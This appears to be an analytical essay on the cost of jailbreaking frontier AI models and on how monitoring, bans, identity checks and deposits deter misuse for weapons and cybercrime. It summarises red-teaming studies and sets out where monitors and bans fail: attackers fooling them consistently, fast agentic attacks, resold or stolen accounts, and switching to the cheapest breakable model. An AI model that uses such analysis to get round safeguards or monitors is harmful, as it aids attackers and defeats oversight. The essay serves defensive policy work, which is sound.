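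Davis and Jenkins call deterrence too limited and naive a concept to guide counterterrorism by itself, and they expect normal forms of it to fail against al-Qaeda's most committed leaders. They see more hope of influencing the financiers, suppliers and recruiters those leaders depend on. For instance, a wealthy donor with a comfortable life may refuse to pay for an expensive plan that will probably fail.

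### Why the average attacker is a poor guide

Attackers vary in how much they are willing to pay. Clymer and colleagues express this distribution in time, but it can also be expressed in money. The table below describes 100 imaginary people who would try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack if its help were free. Those who would pay more have a better chance of succeeding with that help.

| Most each would pay | People | Chance of success for each | Expected successful attacks |
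|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 70 | 0.1% | 0.07 |
| $5,000 | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| $20,000 | 8 | 5% | 0.40 |
| $200,000 | 2 | 5% | 0.10 |

On average, these people would pay $6,950. An attack cost of $14,200, about twice that, deters 90 of them. But if those 90 have no other way to succeed, the expected number of attacks falls only about 15%, from 0.59 to 0.50. Raising the cost to $50,000 deters just eight more people but reduces the expected number to 0.10. Most of the risk comes from the ten people in the tail of the distribution, who are willing to pay the most.

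Nobody has measured this distribution for real attackers. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate it, and they describe their calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Aum Shinrikyo spent millions and al-Qaeda was apparently willing to spend $1.5 million on one purchase, so the tail exists, but these cases don't show how many such groups or individuals there are now.

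Small samples make it especially hard to estimate how many attackers would pay very large sums. Oftedal's study of jihadist plots in Europe covered 40 cells. Even if none of them would have paid $100,000 for a model's help, the sample could not rule out, at 95% confidence, that about 7% of similar cells would.

It is also unclear whether the most persistent attackers are the most capable, as they are in the table. Aum's biologists were persistent and well funded but not very competent. If each of the 100 people in the table had only a 0.1% chance of success, an attack cost of $14,200 would remove 90% of the risk instead of 15%.

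## Measuring attack cost in money, time and compute

Researchers can't observe what attackers would spend, but they can attack a model themselves and record what they spend. They have published results in dollars, hours of expert work and amounts of computing power. The results are hard to compare because each study defines a successful attack differently and leaves out some of the resources used.

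### What FAR.AI tested

FAR.AI's July 2026 test gives the most detailed dollar figures. Timm and colleagues tried the 1,000 random candidates and the expert's 500 on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These candidates were made from 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

The test requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so the team filtered them in three rounds. In the first round, a candidate had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and in the second, on at least half of 24 new ones. The remaining candidates then had to reach the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak on the full set of 72 requests. Half of these requests asked for specialised technical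 information, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's candidates included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither approach found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timm and colleagues describe the gain from expert guidance as roughly tenfold, but the gain per candidate is larger because the expert's pool was half the size. The share of candidates that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok (about 12 times) and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini (about 26 times). The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several domains. But they succeeded most where random search also did, which suggests that the expert found known weaknesses faster rather than discovering new ones.

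No candidate was universal in biology for any of the four models. Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers worked on biological safeguards first, and that safeguards take about a year to refine. Grading errors may also have contributed. The team used automated graders to check whether each answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough harmful detail. People checked 600 of the answers and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failures as successes but had missed 23.6% of successes.

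In biology, the graders missed a third of successes. A jailbreak that worked on every request would score only 67% if the graders missed a third of its successes, so it would not count as universal. The errors can't have been spread that evenly across jailbreaks, since the expert's candidates included ten universal biology jailbreaks for an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, the biology results probably make the models look somewhat safer than they are.

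### Two prices for the same model

FAR.AI's headline prices are averages, calculated by dividing what the team spent on attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks that random search found. The average was $58 per jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of about $3,700 and $5,000.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but also needs to know that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore modelled what a careful attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak and confirm that it works. These costs are higher:

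| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

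The two methods can rank domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that cyber jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 cost $24 on average, less than its jailbreaks in any other domain. In the modelled costs, cyber is the most expensive domain in which Grok had any universal jailbreaks. The cost model gives less weight to jailbreaks that barely reach the 75% threshold and to near-copies of one another, which may explain the difference.

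The modelled cost is a better guide than the average to whether a particular attacker has the resources for an attack. The average mostly shows how plentiful jailbreaks are. Neither is a market price, since a seller can charge whatever buyers will pay for a jailbreak.

### How the modelled cost works

The attacker in FAR.AI's model tries candidates in random order. They test each one on a few requests and drop it if it succeeds on fewer than half. They test the survivors on many more requests, and stop at the first candidate that proves reliable. The expected cost is the product of four factors:

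**Cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each query costs $0.05. The attacker tests every candidate on eight samples, and 5% of candidates do well enough to go on to the full test of 103 samples. The first eight count towards the 103, so each survivor needs 95 more. The average candidate therefore takes:

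**8 + 0.05 × (103 − 8) = 12.75 queries**

That comes to about $0.64 per candidate. If one candidate in 100 is universal, the attacker will test 100 on average, for about $64. A redundancy factor of 2 doubles the total to about $128.

Screening saves a lot of money. If the attacker in this example ran all 103 samples on every candidate, the total would be $1,030. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker who skips screening would pay about $3,300 instead of $307 to find a chemical jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two people with the same tools and target can therefore face very different costs, depending on how efficiently they search.

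The number 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation. Timm and colleagues wanted enough samples to tell a jailbreak that succeeds 85% of the time from one that succeeds 75% of the time. They accepted a 5% chance of approving the weaker one and required an 80% chance of approving the stronger one. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, which gives:

**[(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 103**

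An attacker would need roughly four times as many samples to detect a difference of 5 percentage points instead of 10. But many attackers would settle for much less certainty, and someone who can recognise a bad answer may start using a jailbreak after it produces ten good answers.

The redundancy factor adjusts for jailbreaks that resemble each other. For two equally effective jailbreaks, the factor is 1 if they share no distinctive building blocks and 2 if they share all of them. For ten identical jailbreaks, it is 10. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one idea are a single weakness, which is harder to find than ten separate ones.

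This adjustment is debatable, because an attacker who draws candidates at random from a fixed list needs the same number of tries on average to find one that works, whether or not the working candidates resemble each other. The adjustment makes more sense as an allowance for luck in drawing up the list. If every working candidate depends on the same idea, another random list might contain few or none. Without the adjustment, the cost in the invented example is $64.

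The dollar figures also depend on the number of screening samples. When Timm and colleagues varied it from 1 to 30, the median cost across the five domains ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $979 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok was the cheapest model to jailbreak in every variation, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

### What "over $14,200" means

Failing to find a jailbreak in a limited test doesn't show that none exists. If 0.3% of all possible candidates worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none, because 0.997^1,000 is about 0.05. Under the statistical rule of three, *n* tries without a success give 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 3/*n*.

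FAR.AI used this rule to calculate the $14,200 figure. After its search found nothing, it took the highest success rate that was still plausible and calculated what a search would cost at that rate. The cost is higher if the true rate is lower, and a search will never succeed if none of the possible combinations is a universal jailbreak.

The floor therefore depends heavily on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many candidates without success, its floor would have been about ten times as high for the same models. Readers also can't use the floor to rank models that reach it. FAR.AI gives the same floor for biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, although one may be much harder to break than the other.

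The floor also leaves out adaptive attacks. Each requires its own search against the live model, which was too expensive for Timm and colleagues to repeat across so many candidates and requests. A real attacker with only one target may find the expense worthwhile and might succeed for less than $14,200.

Claude Fable 5 had been vulnerable shortly before the test. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on June 30, after a fix. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. The July result is good evidence that Fable 5 resists common attacks, but weak evidence that a skilled attacker could not find another jailbreak.

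Prices also go out of date when developers release new models. The expert found ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains found at least as many for the newer model as for the older one. Gray Swan has tested later models, including Gemini 4 Neon, but it reports success rates for single attempts rather than prices.

### Hours of expert work

FAR.AI's prices cover fees but not labour. If a programmer paid $100 an hour needed 40 hours to build software like FAR.AI's, the labour would cost $4,000, almost 70 times the $58 in fees for a Grok 4.5 jailbreak. For a weakly defended model, most of the attack cost may be the attacker's own time.

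The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in both. This took them about 10 minutes for the earlier model, because a publicly known attack worked, and more than seven hours for the later one, for which they had to develop a new attack. At $100 an hour, the labour cost rose from about $17 to more than $700.

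AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but it does not estimate how much longer. The difference matters a great deal for safety arguments about novices. If a novice needed 50 times as long, attacking the later model would take them about nine weeks of full-time work.

Davies, who works on AISI's tests, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that the attackers change along with the models. He says his team develops more sophisticated attacks every time defenders make progress. If a more experienced team needs seven hours for an attack, safeguards may have improved more than the attack time alone would indicate. The team's new tools may also make the next attack faster.

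The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varies widely with the type of request. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into particular safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, it found that models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

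### What thousands of hours of attacks found

Anthropic has run much larger tests with outside red-teamers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a Claude model guarded by classifiers. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

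About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task. The estimate comes from usage logs and participants' reports, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Nobody answered all ten questions. At $100 an hour, the work would have cost $472,000.

The total of 4,720 hours greatly overstates what the test shows about a single determined attacker. The average participant spent about 26 hours. One person working for all 4,720 hours could build on what they learned, whereas many participants probably repeated each other's early mistakes. The test could easily have missed a jailbreak that takes one person 100 hours of sustained work.

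The tested system also refused about 44% of ordinary customer traffic, too much for a commercial product. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later systems that refused less than 0.1%. They used eight questions and called a weakness high-risk if exploiting it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk weaknesses | Time to find them |
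|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | Average of 27 hours for the four that answered all eight questions |
| Classifier that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the one that answered all eight |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | Average of 33 hours; none answered all eight |
| Version designed for commercial use | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours; it did not answer all eight |

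The last row gives two costs. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the commercial version and found one high-risk weakness, so at $100 an hour it took about $174,000 worth of work. But the person who found it reported spending only 30 hours, worth $3,000. The larger figure might matter more to a developer worried about one particular attacker, because a typical attacker would probably fail. If there are hundreds of attackers, the developer should pay more attention to the smaller figure, because one of them may have the talent or luck to succeed quickly.

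Red-teamers found the fewest weaknesses per query in the commercial version, but they found too few to establish how much better it is. If it had been as weak as the previous generation, they would have found between three and four weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This comparison also assumes that all queries were equally skilful, which they surely weren't.

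A bounty programme may not attract the best attackers. Experts outside Anthropic's programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although none of the programme's participants had. Cunningham and colleagues say the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Gleave estimated in 2026 that breaking the best-defended models takes weeks of expert work. If that means two to four 40-hour weeks, the labor costs $8,000 to $16,000 at the same wage, excluding fees and accounts lost to bans. FAR.AI's $14,200 floor falls within this range, but that isn't evidence for either figure. The floor covers fees for a random search, while Gleave's estimate covers the work of skilled people who can use any method. Gleave also based his estimate on experience across many tests, not on logged hours.

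These conversions depend on the wage. Anthropic paid $95,000 for the estimated 4,720 hours of red-teaming, or about $20 an hour. At that rate, AISI's seven-hour attack would cost $140. But participants knew that their work was legal and might improve safety, and some may have enjoyed the challenge. An expert asked to help with a crime would probably demand much more or refuse. An attacker who does the work personally might pay nothing for labour, so the number of hours would matter more than their price.

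### Computing power

Hours of work also depend on the attacker's skill and equipment. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting the arithmetic operations an attack requires. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), so an 8-billion-parameter model that processes 250 tokens performs about 4 trillion operations. The total for an attack also includes the operations of any other models the attacker uses.

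The results appear as risk-compute curves, which plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded so far against the average number of operations used per request. A slowly rising curve means that an attacker has to use a lot of computing power to make progress.

For example, suppose that an attacker has 100 harmful requests and each try takes 4 trillion operations. The first round gets answers to 30 requests. The attacker tries the other 70 again and gets 20 more answers. The attacker has now used 680 trillion operations over 170 tries, an average of 6.8 trillion for each of the 100 requests. Half of the requests have succeeded, so the compute needed for 50% success is 6.8 trillion operations per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues use this figure to summarise each curve.

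The experiment covered ten small public models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, and allowed up to ten tries per request. In the Qwen2.5 family, moving from the smallest version to the largest raised the compute needed for 50% success from 20 trillion to 400 trillion operations with the most compute-intensive attack method. With the least compute-intensive method, it rose only from about 8 trillion to 23 trillion. A sensible attacker would use that method, so attacking the larger model would take less than three times as much compute.

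Even that increase is partly due to larger models needing more operations to produce any answer. Someone who uses a company's model over the internet pays the company's fees instead of supplying the computing power. For them, an increase in operations matters only if it leads to higher fees or more tries.

Extra safety training had mixed effects. For a small model called Qwen3-4B, it only slightly raised the compute needed by the least compute-intensive attack, from 21 trillion to 25 trillion operations. The most compute-intensive attack never reached 50% success within ten tries on the original model, but it did on the safety-trained version, after 189 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues think the training covered only some kinds of attack. The compute needed also differed about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment taking the most and cybercrime the least.

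All of these attacks were so cheap that the cost of computing power would not have stopped anyone from attacking these models. Runs of the most expensive method took about three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or 3 to 10 cents per request at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The results don't show how much it would cost to attack leading commercial models, which are far larger and have separate classifiers and account monitoring. The most expensive method also requires access to a model's parameters, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep private for their leading models. An attacker can prepare an attack on a public model and then try it on a private one, but this may work poorly. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved attacks from a small public model to a larger one that stood in for a private target, only 15% of requests succeeded.

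Their definition of success is also much easier to meet than FAR.AI's. An attack only has to work eventually on half of a set of requests, perhaps in a different way each time, while FAR.AI requires a reusable jailbreak that works on at least 75% of requests in a domain. The curves are most useful for comparing attack methods or versions of the same model. A developer could draw them for its own commercial system, with all safeguards on, to see whether an update increased the minimum resources needed for a known attack.

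### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

The price of a jailbreak also depends on the quality of the answers it produces. An attacker who pays $300 for a jailbreak that makes the model unreliable may have to keep looking for a better one.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much usefulness models lose when jailbroken. The researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, then jailbroke them and checked whether they still answered correctly. Some jailbreaks reduced the models' usefulness by as much as 91%, while others had little effect. Jailbreaks that often got past the refusals did not necessarily produce good answers, and more capable models did not lose less usefulness.

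Cunningham and colleagues also found large losses in accuracy when they tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, only slightly less than the model scored with the second jailbreak.

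Newer models seem to lose much less capability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found almost no loss in some recent commercial models, according to Gleave. AISI reports that the information its universal jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. These findings conflict with the 2025 result that more capable models did no better. Gleave suggests that the loss may vary between models or shrink once they become capable enough.

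The jailbreaks also differ, and attackers can choose among them. Cunningham and colleagues note that the wide gap between their two jailbreaks suggests attackers could develop others that do less damage. Timm and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the loss for safety, which seems right given the newer evidence.

Even so, a loss of accuracy can matter greatly in a project with many steps. Suppose an attacker needs correct answers to ten questions and can't recognise a wrong one. If the model is right 74.2% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is about 5%. At 49% accuracy, the chance is less than 0.1%. A trained chemist could spot many of the errors and ask again, so the loss would hinder a novice much more.

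The graders behind FAR.AI's prices checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that detail can be a poor guide to usefulness, because some of their red-teamers' highest-scoring answers were just long and full of tangents. Timm and colleagues plan to measure capability in later editions. For now, their prices are what an attacker would pay for answers that look useful. A novice might have to spend more to get answers that are actually useful.

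## Adding the risk of being caught

FAR.AI's prices leave out what happens when a developer notices an attack. The attacker may lose an account or a jailbreak, or go to prison. For someone who needs a model's help many times, these risks can matter far more than fees.

### What detection costs an attacker

Developers usually respond to dangerous users in steps. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats with people who seem fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause their accounts after several such chats. If someone appears to be planning to harm others, human reviewers read the conversation and can report an imminent threat to the police, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes. Police can also ask the developer for a user's conversations,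 so a conversation that no monitor flagged may still become evidence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for user content in the first half of 2026.

The risk of arrest can deter a criminal even when a model is cheap to use. Suppose a criminal expects to gain $100,000 from a model's help and would pay $300 in fees to get it. If using the model adds a 10% chance of arrest, and the criminal would give up $2 million to stay out of prison, the risk costs them the equivalent of $200,000. That is more than they expect to gain, so they would do better without the model.

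Someone who attacks for a cause may not mind prison afterwards but may still be deterred by the risk of arrest beforehand, because that would stop the attack. The invented group would choose a mass-casualty attack over an ordinary one only if its chance of success were above 6%, and a model raised that chance to 8%. If using the model also brought a 30% chance of arrest before the attack, the chance of success would fall to 5.6%, and the group would go back to its ordinary plan. A higher fee that the group could afford would not change its choice.

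Secret monitoring may catch people, but it can't discourage anyone who doesn't know about it. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If the report shows that the company regularly catches dangerous users, it might deter some others.

### A hundred chances to be caught

In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued that a developer could prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models remained easy to jailbreak. They proposed removing sensitive biology from the main model's training data and offering a separate biology service at perhaps five times the price. Customers would have to prove who they are, for instance with a passport. Several AI monitors would check each request and answer, and human experts would read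 the most suspicious ones. The developer would permanently ban anyone it caught seeking a biological weapon, report them to the FBI and consider suing them.

The monitors would not have to be very good. Suppose the developer can afford to have people read 0.1% of all queries, and that at this level the monitors catch a skilled attacker's dangerous query only 5% of the time. The attacker has a 95% chance of getting away with one query. If the project needs 100 queries and each detection is independent, the chance of finishing unnoticed is:

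**0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%**

The result depends heavily on both numbers, as the chances of finishing undetected show:

| Dangerous queries needed | 0.1% detection per query | 1% detection per query | 5% detection per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 30 | 97% | 74% | 21% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Less than 0.01% | Practically zero |

Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume, though they say they are not sure, that a biological attacker would need hundreds or possibly thousands of queries, because the model would be replacing many hours of expert advice. If a few brilliant answers were enough, an attacker might need only 1 to 30 queries and would have a good chance of escaping notice. They doubt that so little help would make much difference, but concede that disagreement on this point could be decisive.

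Assuming independence is also optimistic, since an attack that fools the monitors once may fool them every time. If one attacker in ten has a method the monitors never detect, at least 10% of attackers will finish, however many queries they need. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that their plan fails against someone who can consistently fool both the model and its monitors. They hope a varied set of monitors will make this very hard, because an attacker can't practise on the real system without risking a ban.

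Human reviewers are another possible weak point. If 100 of a million queries were dangerous, the monitors would send the reviewers about 1,000 harmless queries and five dangerous ones. A small team of biologists could read them all, but might not recognise the five dangerous ones.

### When many people try

A 0.6% chance of escaping detection is small for one attacker, but it adds up across many. If 200 people tried independently, on average about one would get all 100 answers unnoticed, and the chance of at least one doing so would be about 70%. Anyone who did would still have to make the weapon.

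Greenblatt and Shlegeris reply that a developer would notice if many people started trying to misuse its models. They suggest a rule that would require the developer to close its biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with its models. The developer could, for instance, charge customers more to pay for more human review.

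The rule works well if attackers arrive gradually. At a 5% detection rate, the monitors catch an attacker after 20 dangerous queries on average. If the 200 people began one at a time over a year, the fourth investigation would probably open when only four or five had tried. The chance that one of the first four had already finished would be about 2%.

It works badly if many people start at once, perhaps because someone has published a jailbreak. If all 200 can finish in two days and reviewers take a week to read flagged conversations, the developer will learn about the attempts after they are over. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest pausing users with many flagged queries until their queries are reviewed, which would help. But if the developer closes the service, people will still have the answers they already received, and an investigation into the 199 who failed may not lead to the one who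 succeeded.

### Why cybercrime allows more mistakes

Greenblatt and Shlegeris treat cybercrime differently because thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living. Unless a model is far better at hacking than they are, it adds to the harm mainly by making their work cheaper. Keeping the damage below $100 million might therefore require only that criminals get fewer than 100,000 harmful queries answered in total, at about $1,000 of damage per query. In biology, a few hundred answers to one group could be too many.

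A developer could then accept weaker monitoring for cybercrime, with people reading perhaps 0.01% of queries. It would have little choice, because programmers use the same skills as hackers and a separate service for cybersecurity would be impractical. It might not be able to demand passports from every customer either. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that the developer estimate the total number of criminal queries and introduce identity checks if the likely damage passes a set limit.

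These query counts are unmeasured assumptions. The average for cybercrime could also be misleading, since one attack can do enormous damage. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost more than $2.5 billion, 25 times the essay's limit for all cybercrime.

### Whether agents need fewer requests

Today's models can work for hours on one instruction, so attackers probably need to send fewer messages than they did when GPT-4 was new. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report describes a user who had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker Claude models over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. The tasks differed too much for a fair comparison, and Anthropic does not allege that either person intended harm. Still, human reviewers have little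 time to step in when a model finishes the work in an hour.

The change is clearer in cybercrime. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents for nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

A monitor may still have many chances to catch someone who sends few messages, because an agent may take hundreds of steps to carry out one instruction and the monitor can check each step. Adam Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that it is also very hard to stop jailbroken models from mentioning the harmful aim in their written reasoning, which gives a monitor more to read. The 100 queries in the calculation are therefore better understood as 100 steps that a monitor can inspect. But if those steps take an hour instead of a month, a weekly human review will come too late,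 so an automated system has to stop the attack.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their safety argument is hard to make for harms that need few requests, and they leave open the problem of harms that unfold too quickly for a developer to respond.

### When banned users come back

The 0.6% figure assumes that the first detection ends the project. If a banned attacker can open another account, 100 queries at a 5% detection rate will lead to about five bans on average. At $20 per account, those bans add about $100 to the attack cost. The same monitors can therefore stop nearly every attacker or add only a small cost, depending on whether a ban keeps a person out.

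Many people currently regain access. Anthropic does not allow people in China to open accounts, yet Gleave says that "everyone I know in China has a Claude account", because resellers supply them. Anthropic found that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

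Intermediaries also hide who is asking. The orthopoxvirus application came from an account that looked like one user but belonged to a reseller, whose more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A police report about such an account would lead first to the reseller. A monitor that looks for a pattern in one person's questions would also have to separate them from everyone else's. Hackers sometimes use an innocent customer's access instead. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

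People whose own government supports their work have no reason to fear prosecution, and a ban from an AI service costs them about as much as a new account. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts linked to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Some of the scientists had ties to military institutions. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

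An attacker who is detected can still lose a jailbreak. If the developer patched the jailbreak after each of the five detections, the attacker would have to find a new one each time. Against the strongest models, that could take weeks of expert work for every 20 answers.

### Measuring a ban as lost time

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to account for bans in a safety test without repeatedly locking testers out. In the main test, red-teamers try to get harmful answers. Whenever the developer would have banned them, it tells them so and adds a penalty to their recorded time, but leaves their accounts open. A separate red team estimates the right penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts adjust the result for methods that testers can't legally try, such as using someone else's identity.

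For example, suppose a red-teamer takes 40 hours to get the answers and would have received six bans. The total is 130 hours if replacing an account takes 15 hours, but 46 if a reseller can supply one in an hour. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer needs to run the ban test only once for each set of identity checks. That seems optimistic, because the market for resold accounts can change while the checks stay the same.

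Counting a ban only as lost time also leaves out the risk of arrest, which may end the plot. The method therefore probably understates the deterrent effect on a novice whom the police could arrest. For someone they can't reach, the lost time may be the ban's only deterrent effect.

### Deposits and identity checks

Gleave would make bans more expensive by requiring a deposit. A new customer might have to deposit $500 before using the latest model, and would lose whatever remained if the developer banned them. Honest customers would spend the money on ordinary use. An attacker who went through five accounts could lose up to $2,500 instead of $100.

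The main advantage of a deposit over identity checks is privacy, since customers would not have to hand over a passport to ask a question. It is also simple to introduce. But $500 is a lot for a student or someone in a poor country, even if they eventually get its full value.

A deposit would probably discourage novices and small-scale resellers more than organised groups. A pool of 5,000 accounts would need $2.5 million in deposits, which a large company could afford. A reseller with a dozen customers could recover a $500 deposit by charging each about $42. Attackers using stolen accounts would not need to pay a new deposit.

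Identity checks, unlike deposits, can connect a banned account to a person. The developer can then refuse that person's next application, and the police know whom to look for. Anthropic asks for identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. Most customers therefore don't have to identify themselves. Checking every customer gives stronger protection, which seems worth the loss of privacy for a service that could help someone make a biological weapon. For general use, a deposit combined with checks on suspicious accounts is easier to justify.

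### How often developers catch dangerous users

Developers ban many accounts, but their figures provide little information about the most dangerous users. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. These bans cover every kind of policy violation, including use from unsupported countries. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic granted 42,000 of them, about one in ten.

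Reports to the police are much rarer. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to compare them with (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two conversations that Anthropic reported within six weeks and notes that the company has published no threshold for reporting. A would-be attacker can't tell from these numbers whether the risk of arrest is high or negligible.

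The biological cases are more informative. Anthropic describes five that ended in bans. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the two cases involving toxins, its biological classifier let most of the work through by design, because the same research could lead to medicines. Anthropic banned those users for breaking its location rules.

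The bird flu researcher's account survived thousands of messages. If each message had carried a 5% chance of detection, the account would almost certainly have been caught within the first 200. Many of the messages may have been harmless, and the researcher used older models with looser safeguards, so the case doesn't show how well Anthropic monitors its best models. But it suggests that 5% per message can be much too high an estimate for research that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

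A developer can estimate its detection rate by having testers send queries it knows are dangerous. Bans alone aren't enough to work out the rate. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest having several red teams of biologists and AI experts each attempt about 50 varied queries, and requiring a very high probability of catching them. Monitors that detect 5% of dangerous queries would catch such a team about 92% of the time, while monitors that detect 1% would catch it only about 39% of the time.

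## Cheaper routes to the same help

An attacker who can't afford to break one model, or fears arrest while trying, may get similar help elsewhere. Once breaking the model costs more than using the cheapest alternative, raising the attack cost further only keeps attackers from help that the alternative can't provide.

### Two models at two prices

Suppose an attacker has $100,000 and values success at $1 million. Their chance of success is 1% alone, 4% with a weaker model's help and 6% with a stronger model's. The weaker model's help is worth three percentage points, or $30,000, and the stronger model's is worth $50,000. If breaking the weaker model costs $300, the most the attacker would pay to break the stronger one is:

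**$300 + (6% − 4%) × $1 million = $20,300**

The attacker's choice depends on both attack costs:

| Cost to break stronger model | Cost to break weaker model | Attacker's choice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,200 | $300 | Stronger model | 6% |
| $25,000 | $300 | Weaker model | 4% |
| $1 million | $300 | Weaker model | 4% |
| $25,000 | $25,000 | Stronger model | 6% |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | Neither | 1% |

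Raising the stronger model's attack cost from $14,200 to $25,000 reduces the attacker's chance of success by two percentage points. Raising it to $1 million has no further effect, because the attacker has already switched to the weaker one. If both models cost $25,000 to break, this attacker goes back to the stronger one, since the weaker one no longer saves money. An attacker with only $20,000 could not afford to break either model.

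### Other commercial models

The simplest alternative is to use another company's model. FAR.AI's prices differed more than a hundredfold between companies. Davies says his team needed about 30 minutes to break some companies' latest models in 2025 and about five hours to break others.

The cheapest alternative depends on the weapon. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon could turn to Grok 4.5. All four commercial models withstood FAR.AI's biology test, so someone who wants help with a biological weapon might look for an open-weight model instead.

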